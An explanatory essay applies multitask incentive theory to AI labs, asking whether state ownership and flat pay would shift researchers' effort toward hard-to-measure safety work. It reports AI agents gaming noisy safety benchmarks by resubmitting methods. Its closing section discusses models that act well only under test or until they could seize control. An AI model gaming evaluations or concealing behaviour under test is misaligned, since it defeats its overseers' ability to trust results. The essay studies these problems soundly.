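# Multitask incentive theory and hard-to-measure safety work in AI labs

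## The question and the argument behind it

Multitask incentive theory is the branch of economics that studies people who have several tasks but are rewarded for only some of them. Its best-known result, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom derived in 1991, is that strongly rewarding work an employer can measure may pull effort away from work the employer values just as much but can't measure well. The companies building the most capable AI systems have both kinds of work. Some writers want the state to own those companies, and economists often describe government jobs as having flatter pay. Would state ownership shift effort towards making AI safe, or would people just do less work?

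A researcher at such a company has a week to divide between two jobs. She can try to raise a new model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that rival companies also run. Or she can check whether the model hides its aims, for instance by behaving well only when it detects a test. A week on the benchmark gives her a score that her manager can compare with last month's and a competitor's. After a week on the check, she will quite likely report that she found nothing. That could mean the model has no hidden aims or that she looked in the wrong place, and her manager can't easily tell how hard she worked.

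Even if everyone at the company cares about safety, an employee will put benchmark work ahead of safety work if her bonus and next promotion depend on things other people can see.

Economists call the party that wants work done the principal (here, the lab's management) and the person who does it the agent (here, the researcher). The principal can't fully see the agent's effort, so it rewards something it can see. Rewards are strong if the researcher's pay, promotion or standing changes a lot when her measured output changes, and weak if they change little; the textbook terms are "high-powered" and "low-powered". Flat pay doesn't depend on measured output at all. Capability work makes AI systems more able or brings them to market, and managers can measure much of it by benchmarks, release dates and revenue. Safety work lowers the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, and managers can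 measure some of it well and much of it badly. The multitask problem is that rewarding the researcher for one kind of work changes how much effort she gives to the other.

### Proposals for a government lab

A government lab is a state-owned frontier AI developer, meaning one that builds the most capable systems of its day. Civil servants may staff it, or a contractor may run it. The difference matters because a contractor can keep its own pay scales and bonuses.

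Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known forecast of such a project in 2024. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all cognitive work) by 2027 or 2028. He thought outright nationalization was possible but expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and the state. His reasons had a lot to do with espionage and the chain of command. He also wrote that the labs are startups "with all the usual commercial incentives" and that competition could push all of them to race. But he thought governments have poor incentives too, and he wasn't confident that a government project would handle safety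 decisions competently. If the Boeing comparison is right, the researcher with the benchmark might work under tighter security but still receive her bonus.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumed a US government project and asked how to make it less dangerous, without taking a position on whether anyone should start one. Her seven safety features include a board with legal authority to stop the training of new models, an emergency pause that technical staff can trigger, and protected channels for dissent. None of the seven is a pay or promotion scheme. She also gives safety research its own teams, one for each research agenda the project pursues. In her design, safety effort comes from assigning people to it and constraining their managers, so it doesn't depend on what researchers choose to work on when their bonuses shrink. Hastings-Woodhouse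 also cites a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. A lab founded for that purpose could reward speed as strongly as any startup does.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought. Its best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, is that centralizing western AGI development in one project would probably do net harm because it would concentrate power. Two of its smaller points bear more directly on incentives. Merging the labs would reduce racing between western companies, but maybe not by much, since teams inside the one project could still race each other. A merger would also remove a benefit of competition, which is that rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety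 research partly to look more responsible than other companies.

The closest thing to a proposal built on incentives is Schneier and Sanders (2026), *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in *The Guardian* on 23 August 2026. Schneier and Sanders blame market incentives for pulling both companies away from their original missions: "The problem isn't the people or the products, it's the system." They would have the government take over the two companies if investors decide they have no financial value. Managers would run research like the national laboratories and computing like a public utility. Pay would come into line with the civil service, and employees who objected could leave.

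Schneier and Sanders's argument is close to the one at issue. It covers the commercial incentive, public ownership and flatter pay, but it doesn't explain what a researcher would do once the bonus is gone. They expect a public lab to serve the public because democratic institutions would oversee it, which is a claim about the aims of the organisation as a whole.

That claim is easily confused with one about individual effort, but the two concern different principals. Investors are a principal to the lab, and the lab's managers are a principal to the researcher. Removing the investors changes what the lab aims at, but it changes how the researcher spends her time only if her managers then pay and promote her differently. A nonprofit could still promote people on benchmark scores, and a listed company could pay its researchers a flat salary.

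Other writers support public ownership for different reasons, or reject it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued on 30 October that oligarchs shouldn't hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, warned that a government with shares in a company may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower their value, and that state ownership pushes a company's decisions towards political incentives. The second objection is the more serious one for anyone who hopes a government lab would be a calmer place to work, because political incentives aren't necessarily weak.

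### Steps towards state ownership by December 2026

Public reporting up to 3 December 2026 shows no US government takeover of a frontier lab, though it does show considerable discussion of minority shareholdings. According to Huddleston and DeHaven, in June Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, which would give the government voting shares and board seats, while President Trump was suggesting a vaguer "partnership". On 2 July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report of talks about a much smaller holding. In October, Trump answered "I might" to a question about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, a second-hand account of an interview with *TIME*.

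Meanwhile, the government has been quickly buying stakes in other industries. Around the end of November, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* attributed that total to the Cato Institute, a think tank whose writers had said "over 20" in June. The holdings CBS News names are in chips, steel, magnets and minerals, and none is a frontier lab. A stake in Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, was under discussion. Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" one but worried about the legal position.

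Even a completed deal of this kind might not change a researcher's incentives. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of Intel and, as CoinGape notes, got no seat on the board. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, calls such stakes the beginning of nationalization, and also recommends that governments keep them passive, with votes capped or suspended. A passive shareholder doesn't change promotion criteria. Half the voting stock, as in the Sanders bill, would give more control, but the bill's stated purpose is to block harmful decisions and push beneficial ones, which a board can do without changing pay.

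The most recent step was oversight of the labs, which remain private. On 3 December, administration officials met companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for having an internal team and an outside auditor monitor model safety, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

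### The seven premises

A case for a government lab that rests on staff incentives needs something like the following.

1. Rewarding one task draws effort from others that compete with it.
2. Managers can measure important safety work only badly.
3. Private labs reward measured output strongly.
4. A government lab would reward it less.
5. The effort released from capability work would go to safety work.
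6. Private labs have no easier remedy.
7. The safety gained is worth the effort lost.

The words "compete with it" limit Premise 1 to tasks that are substitutes in effort, meaning that doing more of one makes the other harder for the agent. Tasks are complements if doing more of one makes the other easier. A long evening on the benchmark leaves the researcher tired when she turns to the check, but it may also teach her how the model behaves, which makes the check easier. If the second effect were larger, rewarding benchmark scores would lead to more safety work, and the case for weakening the reward would fail.

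Evidence for premise 3 tends to be about competition between companies rather than how they reward individual employees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is about as well placed as anyone to describe commercial pressure, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute. This is good evidence that companies race, but little evidence of how any of them decides a bonus. The sums are large. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's valuation touched $2 trillion on 19 November 2026, its first day on the stock market, before settling at around $1.3 trillion. But one person's benchmark result barely moves a share price, so shares may reward her individual output less strongly than their value suggests, and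 promotion may matter more.

Flat pay doesn't settle premise 4 either, because it leaves career concerns in place. She still wants to look able to present and future employers, and if she expects to return to a private company in two years, she still has reason to want a benchmark record. Secrecy could weaken this motive more than any pay scale, and Situational Awareness describes a project with constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. But secrecy would be an odd remedy, and nobody proposes it to fix multitask incentives.

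Premise 5 seems the weakest, and an invented example shows how much the outcome depends on it. Suppose the researcher works 50 hours a week, 40 on capability work and 10 on safety work, and flat pay leads her to cut 20 of the capability hours. The diversion share is the fraction of the cut hours that she moves to safety work, and she stops working the rest. If the share is 1, she does 30 hours of safety work and still works 50 hours in total. If it is 0, she still does 10 hours of safety work but works only 30 hours in total. If it is 0.25, she does 15 hours of safety work and works 35 hours in total.

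| Diversion share | Capability hours | Safety hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

In the 0.25 case, safety work has risen by half and the lab has lost 30 percent of her working week. Whether that is a good trade, the subject of premise 7, depends on how much an hour of each kind of work is worth. The example also assumes that she keeps working without the bonus. Economists would call the work she does under flat pay, out of interest, habit or professional pride, her baseline effort. It could be high, and could favour safety, in someone who joined the lab because she worries about AI. Flat pay might hardly change the week of a colleague who loves climbing leaderboards.

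Anthropic's actions in the same autumn count somewhat against premise 6. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. The company announced changes to its staffing and training schedule along with the essay, eleven days after its stock market debut. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, and delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. A private lab can evidently reassign staff without a change of owner or any reported change to the pay scale. What the reassigned staff do still depends on what their managers notice and reward,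 and the company can reverse the moves because it made them voluntarily.

None of these writers makes the whole argument. Schneier and Sanders give versions of premises 3 and 4 but leave out the step in which effort moves from one task to another. Aschenbrenner and Hastings-Woodhouse address other things. The seven premises are a reconstruction from the economics of incentives, so it would be unfair to hold any advocate of public ownership to them.

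The argument also depends on all seven premises. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, all seven would hold about one time in five. This figure illustrates how seven individually plausible premises can lead to an unlikely conclusion. It isn't an estimate, because the premises aren't independent and most are matters of degree (a diversion share of 0.25 makes premise 5 partly right).

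## How rewarding one task draws effort from another

Premise 1 is the only part of the argument that economists have proved, at least within a model. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) set out to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage. Most firms don't pay for output, though earlier theory, which treated a job as a single task, implied that an employer with a good measure of output should nearly always do so.

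"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses," a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, opens with the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill the basic skills on the test. Both could be right, because a reward changes how hard people work and also what they work on.

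### The model

The agent chooses how much effort to give each task. The researcher puts effort t₁ into capability work (the benchmark) and t₂ into safety work (the check for hidden aims). This effort costs her C(t₁, t₂), which covers tiredness, boredom and whatever else she could have done with the time, minus any enjoyment. It is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the lab. Both C and B are measured in money, so one can be subtracted from the other.

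Her manager sees only signals of her effort, x₁ = t₁ + ε₁ for capability and x₂ = t₂ + ε₂ for safety, where ε₁ and ε₂ are random noise with variances σ₁² and σ₂². The variance is fairly small for a benchmark score and very large for a report that she looked for hidden aims and found none. If nobody can measure safety work at all, σ₂² is infinite.

Her pay is a salary β, plus α₁ for each unit of x₁ and α₂ for each unit of x₂. The α's are the strength of her rewards, and both are zero if her pay is flat. In a lab, α₁ would have to stand for everything that rises with her benchmark score, including her chance of promotion.

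In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for hitting a monthly target. Once she has hit it, or can no longer reach it, she pushes sales into next month. A straight-line pay rule removes this incentive because every sale earns the same amount regardless of the month.

Noise makes her pay uncertain. She dislikes that, and r measures how much. The whole package is worth this much to her:

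expected pay − C(t₁, t₂) − ½r × (variance of her pay)

The salary only moves money between her and the lab, so the best contract maximizes B − C − ½r × (variance of her pay), given that she will choose the efforts that are best for her.

In Holmström's model with a single task, a researcher should receive a fraction 1/(1 + rσ²c″) of the value she produces, where r is her aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and c″ is how quickly the work gets harder as she does more of it. If rσ²c″ equals 1, she keeps half. If the lab can measure the task perfectly, σ² is zero and she should keep all of it. Risk is the only reason to weaken the reward in this model, so a precise benchmark would call for a very strong one.

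Holmström and Milgrom thought the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, as with piece rates and commissions, though they admitted stretching it beyond that. Applying it to a researcher who holds company shares for years stretches it even more. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the 1991 result to AI systems, with the AI as agent and its designer as principal, rather than to how the designer's own staff divide their time.

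### The researcher's choice and the diversion share

She adds effort to a task until the next unit costs her as much as it earns her. Write C₁ for the cost of the next unit of capability work and C₂ for the cost of the next unit of safety work. If she does some of each, then

α₁ = C₁ and α₂ = C₂.

If nobody can measure safety work, the lab can't pay for it. Then α₂ is zero, and the employee does safety work until another hour would become a burden, which is the point where C₂ is also zero. If even the first hour is a burden, she does none. Acemoglu (2024) points out in *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, that the employer then has no way to get her to do any.

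For this reason Holmström and Milgrom dropped the usual assumption that all work is unpleasant. A worker may enjoy the job up to some limit, her baseline effort, and need a reward only to go beyond it. Single-task models had left out this baseline because it made no difference to the best contract, but with two tasks it can be the only source of the work that nobody measures.

Now weaken the reward on capability. She does less capability work, and this changes how costly safety work is to her. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which one more unit of capability work raises the cost of the next unit of safety work. It is positive if the two are substitutes in effort and negative if they are complements. (Researchers still use this definition: *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives it in a discussion of how tasks depend on each other.) Let C₂₂ be how quickly safety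 work itself gets more costly as she does more of it. She has to keep C₂ at zero, so the two effects must cancel:

C₁₂ × (change in t₁) + C₂₂ × (change in t₂) = 0

For each unit of effort she withdraws from capability work, her safety effort therefore rises by C₁₂/C₂₂, which is the diversion share. The hours example in the opening section assumed values for this share, but here it follows from how hard she finds different combinations of the two tasks.

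C₁₂ is large if a day on the benchmark leaves her too tired to think about hidden aims. C₂₂ is large if she can happily read model transcripts for a morning but would find it unbearable to continue into the afternoon. The share is then small, so freeing up her time won't produce much more safety work.

### A worked example

Suppose her cost is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂ − 3(t₁ + t₂).

The last term is her enjoyment of the work, which makes the first unit of either task worth 3 to her even without pay. The squared terms make each task harder as she does more of it, and k measures how much harder each task gets as she does more of the other. C₁₂ is k and C₂₂ is 1, so the diversion share is k.

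Her two conditions are t₁ + k·t₂ − 3 = α₁ and t₂ + k·t₁ − 3 = 0. The solutions for a reward of 1.5 on capability and for flat pay are as follows.

| k | Reward on capability | Capability | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| −0.25 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 10 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the lab cuts the capability reward when k is 0.5, she does two fewer units of capability work and one more unit of safety work. When k is 0, she does less capability work and the same amount of safety work. When k is −0.25, the tasks help each other, so the cut reduces her safety work as well. The theory alone doesn't determine which k applies to AI research, and the value may be negative for some safety projects and positive for others.

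Total effort falls in all three cases. This doesn't always hold, because a different cost function can push the diversion share above 1, but only if the cost of capability work rises much faster than the cost of safety work.

Her tastes also affect how much safety work she does. If k stays at 0.5 and she gets an extra 1.5 of enjoyment from each unit of safety work, she does 3 units of each task with the bonus, and 1 unit of capability work and 4 of safety work under flat pay. The diversion share is still 0.5. With the bonus in place, the extra enjoyment raises her safety work from 1 unit to 3, while removing the bonus from a colleague who cares less about safety raises his only from 1 to 2. Paying her 1.5 per unit of safety work would have the same effect as the extra enjoyment, if anyone could measure the work well enough to pay for it.

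The formula for the share also fails if the capability reward is strong enough. With k at 0.5 and the original tastes, she does safety work only when the reward is below 3. Cutting the reward from 5 to 3 reduces her capability work from 8 to 6 but leaves safety work at zero, because even the first hour of safety work is still a burden after that much capability work. If private labs' rewards were that strong, a government lab with moderately weaker ones might lose a lot of effort without gaining any safety work.

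### How strong the reward should be

Holmström and Milgrom worked out the best reward for a measured task when nobody can measure the other one. It is their equation (7):

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the lab of one more unit of capability, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of safety. C₁₁ is how quickly capability work gets harder for the researcher as they do more of it.

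The equation follows from weighing the gains and losses when the lab strengthens the reward just enough to draw out one more unit of capability work. The lab gains B₁ from that unit, but safety work falls by the diversion share, so the lab loses B₂ times that share. The extra capability unit costs her α₁, since that is her condition for choosing it, and the lost safety work saves her nothing, since C₂ is zero. The reward has to rise by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ to draw out the unit, which makes her pay riskier, and the added risk costs rσ₁²α₁ times that rise. At the best reward, the gains and losses cancel, and rearranging gives the equation.

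C₁₂ is squared in the denominator, though the exponent can easily be lost in digitised copies of the article. Acemoglu's version of the formula includes the square, which also follows from the derivation.

The second task affects the best reward through the numerator. Suppose a unit of capability work and a unit of safety work are each worth 3 to the lab, k is 0.5 and there is no cost of risk. The best reward for capability work is then 3 − 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, half of what a one-task model would recommend. If a unit of safety work is worth 6 instead, the best reward is zero. If k is 0, the best reward is 3 whatever safety work is worth, because the capability reward doesn't affect safety work. If k is −0.25 and both units are worth 3, the best reward is 3.75, which is more than a unit of capability work is worth by itself, because each unit brings some safety work with it.

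If the diversion share were 0.25, flat pay would be best only if the last unit of safety work were worth at least four times the last unit of capability work. Above that ratio, the equation gives a negative reward, which means a fine for good benchmark results. But a researcher can always submit a worse score to avoid the fine. Holmström and Milgrom note that an agent who can lower her measured performance without effort would do so, and that the best reward is then zero even if the measure is perfect.

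Diverted effort is a problem even with well-paid AI researchers, who can probably tolerate some risk in their pay. Risk aversion, r, appears only in the denominator. If a researcher doesn't mind risk at all, the denominator is 1, but the subtraction for diverted effort remains in the numerator. Low risk aversion makes risk less of a reason to avoid strong rewards, but it doesn't make diverted effort any less of a problem.

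The common claim that safety and capability go together because customers won't buy a model they can't trust is about B, the value of the two kinds of work to the lab. Customer demand for trustworthy models may raise B₂ and so persuade management to weaken the capability reward. It doesn't change C₁₂, which describes whether one kind of work makes the other harder for an individual researcher, and it may do so even when the product needs both.

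Equation (7) also complicates the case for state ownership, because it describes what a lab would choose for itself. In the example, a private lab that valued safety work at 6 a unit would drop the capability reward without being nationalized. If a lab pays a capability reward of 1.5, perhaps its managers value safety at 3, or they can measure safety better than outsiders suppose, or they have made a mistake. Only the first gives new owners much to correct, and they would correct it only if they valued safety more than the old owners did. If safety is really worth 6 a unit, dropping the reward in the example raises the value of her work, net of the cost of her effort, only from 22.5 to 24.

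Before the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and Holmström thinks this was likely one of the causes. Successful exploration is easy to measure, while a slight delay in repairing a backup system appears to carry very little risk, so staff under pressure may put off such repairs. As Holmström acknowledges, the spill has many competing explanations, so it is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

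### Proposition 1: when flat pay is best

Holmström and Milgrom then consider the extreme case, in which the tasks are perfect substitutes. The agent's cost of effort depends only on the total, however she divides it between them. An hour of benchmark work tires her as much as an hour of safety work, and an hour of either makes the next hour harder, whichever task she spends it on.

Their example is home remodelling. Contracts for it rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do include one. Holmström and Milgrom's explanation is that commercial buyers can specify quality standards and check them, whereas a homeowner can't easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. A contractor racing for a bonus would skimp on those. (They allow another explanation, which is that homeowners keep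 changing the design, and this would void any deadline.)

Under Proposition 1, the best linear contract pays only a fixed wage if the job is worth nothing without the work that nobody can measure. This holds even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

The proof compares three kinds of contract. If the lab pays any positive reward for capability, the researcher does no safety work, because an hour of either task is the same burden to her and only capability work earns the reward. The lab gets no benefit without safety work, so the contract leaves only the burden of her effort and the risk in her pay.

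Suppose instead that the lab pays a flat wage. She works up to her baseline and doesn't care how she divides the time, so management can ask for the best division. The lab benefits from her work, the burden of effort on her is as low as it can be, and her pay carries no risk, so flat pay beats any positive reward.

A negative reward for capability work can't do better than flat pay either, because she would then avoid capability work entirely and put no more than her baseline effort into safety. Under flat pay, management could have asked her for a week of work at least as good.

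In a second example, her cost is zero up to 4 units of total effort and ½(total − 4)² above that. With a reward of 3 per unit of capability work, she works until her marginal cost, total − 4, equals 3. She therefore does 7 units, all on capability, at a cost of 4.5. Under flat pay she does 4 units, divided as management asks. The example leaves out risk and considers two possible benefits. In one, each unit of either task is worth 3. In the other, the benefit is 6√(t₁t₂), which is zero if either task gets no effort.

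| Pay | Capability | Safety | Her cost | Net value if benefit is 3(t₁ + t₂) | Net value if benefit is 6√(t₁t₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 3 | 7 | 0 | 4.5 | 16.5 | −4.5 |
| Flat pay | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The benefit of 3(t₁ + t₂) violates the condition of Proposition 1, because capability work is valuable without any safety work, and the strong reward does better than flat pay. With a benefit of 6√(t₁t₂), flat pay does much better. The researcher is the same in the last two columns, which differ only in whether capability work has any value without safety work.

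Suppose, as an intermediate case, that capability is worth 3 a unit and safety is worth more, but neither is essential. Under flat pay, management would then ask for 4 units of safety and nothing else. This yields more than the 16.5 from the strong reward if a unit of safety is worth more than about 4.1.

Even here, where the tasks are perfect substitutes, much of the effort she withdraws from capability work does not go to safety work. She gives up 5 units of capability work and takes on 2 units of safety work, a diversion share of 0.4 over the whole change. If management had asked for safety work only, she would have given up 7 units and taken on 4, a share of about 0.57. In both cases, she had been putting in the other 3 units only because of the bonus.

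In this model, partial cuts to the reward don't increase safety work. If the reward falls from 3 to 1, capability work falls from 7 units to 5 and safety work stays at zero. At a reward of 0.1, she does 4.1 units, all of it capability work. Management can ask for anything else only when the reward is exactly zero. Premise 4 is that a government lab would reward measured output less, but in this model any smaller reward above zero still produces no safety work. Holmström argues that multitask problems arise in much the same way when people work for their careers rather than for bonuses, so a lab that paid flat salaries but promoted people on benchmark scores could still end up with 4.1 units of capability work and no safety work.

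If managers can measure safety work even roughly, Holmström's lecture offers an alternative to flat pay, which is to reward both tasks equally. The employee is then indifferent between the tasks, so she follows management's preferred division and works more than she would under flat pay. But her pay now depends on a poor measure, so the common reward has to be weaker than a precise benchmark alone would justify. If safety work can't be measured at all, the common reward falls to zero, which leaves flat pay, as in Proposition 1.

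Holmström and Milgrom also observe that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and that employers who do use them tend to monitor quality carefully. This fits the theory, although piece rates could be rare for other reasons.

### Baseline effort and the indifferent agent

Proposition 1 depends heavily on the assumptions that a person on flat pay still puts in some effort and that, when she is indifferent, she does what the principal wants.

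Holmström and Milgrom assume the positive baseline rather than derive it, and its size matters a good deal. If the baseline in the second example falls from 4 units to 1, flat pay produces half a unit of each task, and with the benefit of 6√(t₁t₂), net value falls from 12 to 3. At a baseline of zero, flat pay produces no work. No one would want to run a lab that way, but flat pay is still the best linear contract in that case, because a capability reward would draw effort that is worthless without safety work.

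The example applies their second assumption by supposing that effort is no burden to her up to 4 units, so she is indifferent about the total as well as the split. She would be just as content doing 2 units, or none. She does 4 because management asks her to and she has no reason to refuse. Holmström and Milgrom's general version also allows for someone who enjoys the first few hours and would reach her baseline without being asked. A case for a government lab probably needs people of this second kind.

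In this model, management decides how agents on flat pay split their effort, so flat pay helps safety only as far as management wants safety. The managers of a government program founded to race to AGI might well ask for 4 units of capability work and no safety work. Compared with the private lab's 7 and 0, flat pay would then reduce capability work by 3 units without adding any safety work. Someone who thinks slower progress is itself safer might still be pleased with that result.

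In the earlier example with smooth costs, the researcher isn't indifferent to how she splits her effort. With k at 0.5 and flat pay, she does 2 units of each task because she likes that split best, and a manager who merely asked for a different one would be asking her to go against her preference. So the two models differ on who decides the split once the bonus is gone, and a policy that relies on the researcher's preferences is quite different from one that relies on her manager's.

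Suppose she likes capability work more than safety work, by a small amount g per unit. In the Proposition 1 model, g has the same effect as a bonus for capability work that nobody can take away. With g at 0.5, she does 4.5 units of work under flat pay, all of it on capability. Management's wishes no longer affect her choice, because she isn't indifferent between the two tasks. To get any safety work from her, the lab would have to fine her for capability results or keep her from doing capability work, either with a rule or by giving her a different job.

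Her tastes matter less when costs are smoother, but a slight preference still shifts her effort more as the tasks get closer to being perfect substitutes. With k at 0.5, a liking of 0.1 for capability moves her week under flat pay from 2 on each task to about 2.1 on capability and 1.9 on safety. With k at 0.9, the same liking moves it from about 1.6 on each to 2.1 and 1.1. This is a problem for the argument, which also needs close substitutes to get a high diversion share.

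A stronger liking for capability work can undo the pay reform entirely. If k is 0.5 again and her liking for capability work is worth 1.5 a unit, she does 4 units of capability work and 1 of safety work under flat pay. She did the same amounts when she had no such liking and was paid a bonus of 1.5.

The same reasoning applies to someone who prefers safety work. In the Proposition 1 model, a researcher whose preference for safety work is worth 2 per unit does 6 units of it and no capability work under flat pay. She does the same if a private lab offers a capability bonus of 1.5, but a bonus of 3 would move her entire week to capability work. For her, the harm depends on whether the bonus exceeds her preference.

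## Why much safety work is hard to measure

Managers can measure some safety work, such as how often an AI model refuses to help build a bomb, but they can't count the disasters a safety team prevented. The theoretical models in the last section were too simple because they mostly assumed that nobody can measure safety work. Premise 2 is only that managers measure important safety work badly. This may be because the scores are noisy, the scores reward the wrong thing, the harm is rare, or the AI model behaves differently when someone tests it. Extra testing solves only some of these problems.

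### Noise

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train other models to behave better and scored each attempt on safety benchmarks. The scores were noisy, meaning the same method could score a little higher or lower each time by luck, and some agents exploited this. In 26 of the 39 attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed as cheating, the agent submitted the same method again, hoping for a higher score.

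Noise is probably the easiest problem to fix. Running a test 16 times and averaging the results cuts the typical error to a quarter of a single run's, provided the errors are independent. Capability scores are noisy too, and well-paid researchers can probably tolerate some luck in their pay. But averaging gets expensive when a single test takes days.

### Distortion

A measure is distorted if someone can raise it without raising what the principal values. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that paying people on a measure that differs from the principal's goal generally gives them the wrong incentives, even if they don't mind risk. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) described performance measures by their distortion and risk.

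*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a version of Baker's model simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a lab wants its model to refuse dangerous requests, and it scores the model on a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals). A researcher can put effort t₁ into training the model on wordings like those on the list, and effort t₂ into finding out why jailbreaks work and fixing the cause. Her work is worth f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ to the lab, but it raises the score by g₁t₁ + g₂t₂. She earns a bonus of b per point, and her effort costs her ½t₁² + ½t₂².

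She will choose t₁ = b·g₁ and t₂ = b·g₂. The score alone therefore decides how she splits her effort, and the lab can only make her do more or less of everything by changing b. The best bonus is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²).

Baker's idea can be drawn as two arrows from the origin, one to (f₁, f₂) and the other to (g₁, g₂), with an angle θ between them. The best bonus equals the length of the first arrow divided by the length of the second, times cos θ. The lengths cause no distortion, because a lab whose score comes in large numbers can pay less per point. The angle measures the distortion, and no choice of bonus removes it. With the best bonus, the lab gets cos²θ of the net value it could have had if it had seen her effort directly.

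Suppose each unit of effort spent training on the listed wordings is worth 1 to the lab and raises the score by 3, while each unit spent fixing the cause is worth 3 and raises the score by 1. The lab could gain at most 5 after subtracting the cost of her effort. The best bonus, 0.6 per point, yields 1.8, or 36 percent of that maximum. A bonus of 1.2 yields nothing, and any higher bonus leaves the lab worse off than paying none. If the score instead rose by 1 for training on the wordings and by 2 for fixing the cause, the best bonus would yield 4.9 out of 5.

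The tasks in this example don't compete for her effort, since neither makes the other more tiring. A lab with a distorted safety score therefore has a problem even if nobody is neglecting safety for capability. Gibbons's examples come from ordinary business. Sears paid its mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized, and the mechanics misled customers into unnecessary ones. (An oil company that counts injuries to its workers, as BP did, can miss the risk of an explosion for a similar reason.)

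### Rare and distant harms

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, and a researcher halves that rate. If the lab tests the model in 10,000 conversations, the chance of finding no dangerous behavior is about 90 percent before her work and about 95 percent after it. Her manager will most likely see a clean result either way, although she has prevented half the harm.

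A million test conversations would help, since the lab could then expect about five dangerous ones instead of ten. But some failures may not show up in conversations. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works on something for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, will improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Labs also have no benchmark for failures nobody has thought of yet.

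Delay makes safety work even harder to measure. A researcher's work this year may prevent a disaster in a system her company builds three years from now, long after it has decided her bonus. If the disaster never comes, there is no record to show whether she prevented it or it was never going to happen.

### Models that behave differently under test

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Companies crash test cars and try them on quiet roads, and if they still miss something, the worst result tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. He gave four reasons why a good test result tells us less about an AI system than about a car.

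Holden Karnofsky named one difficulty in measuring AI safety the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators uncovered a sophisticated doping operation. If a lab changes how it trains a model and then catches the model deceiving people less often, the model may have become more honest. It may also have become better at deception or at working out when it would get caught.

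Karnofsky's second comparison is with King Lear, whose daughters were loving until he gave them his kingdom. A model might behave well while people can still shut it down, then behave differently once it could take control. Volkswagen's engines similarly switched on their emissions controls only in laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that tests on real roads helped to expose the company, but an equivalent test of an AI system would mean giving it a real chance to disempower humanity, which nobody should do.

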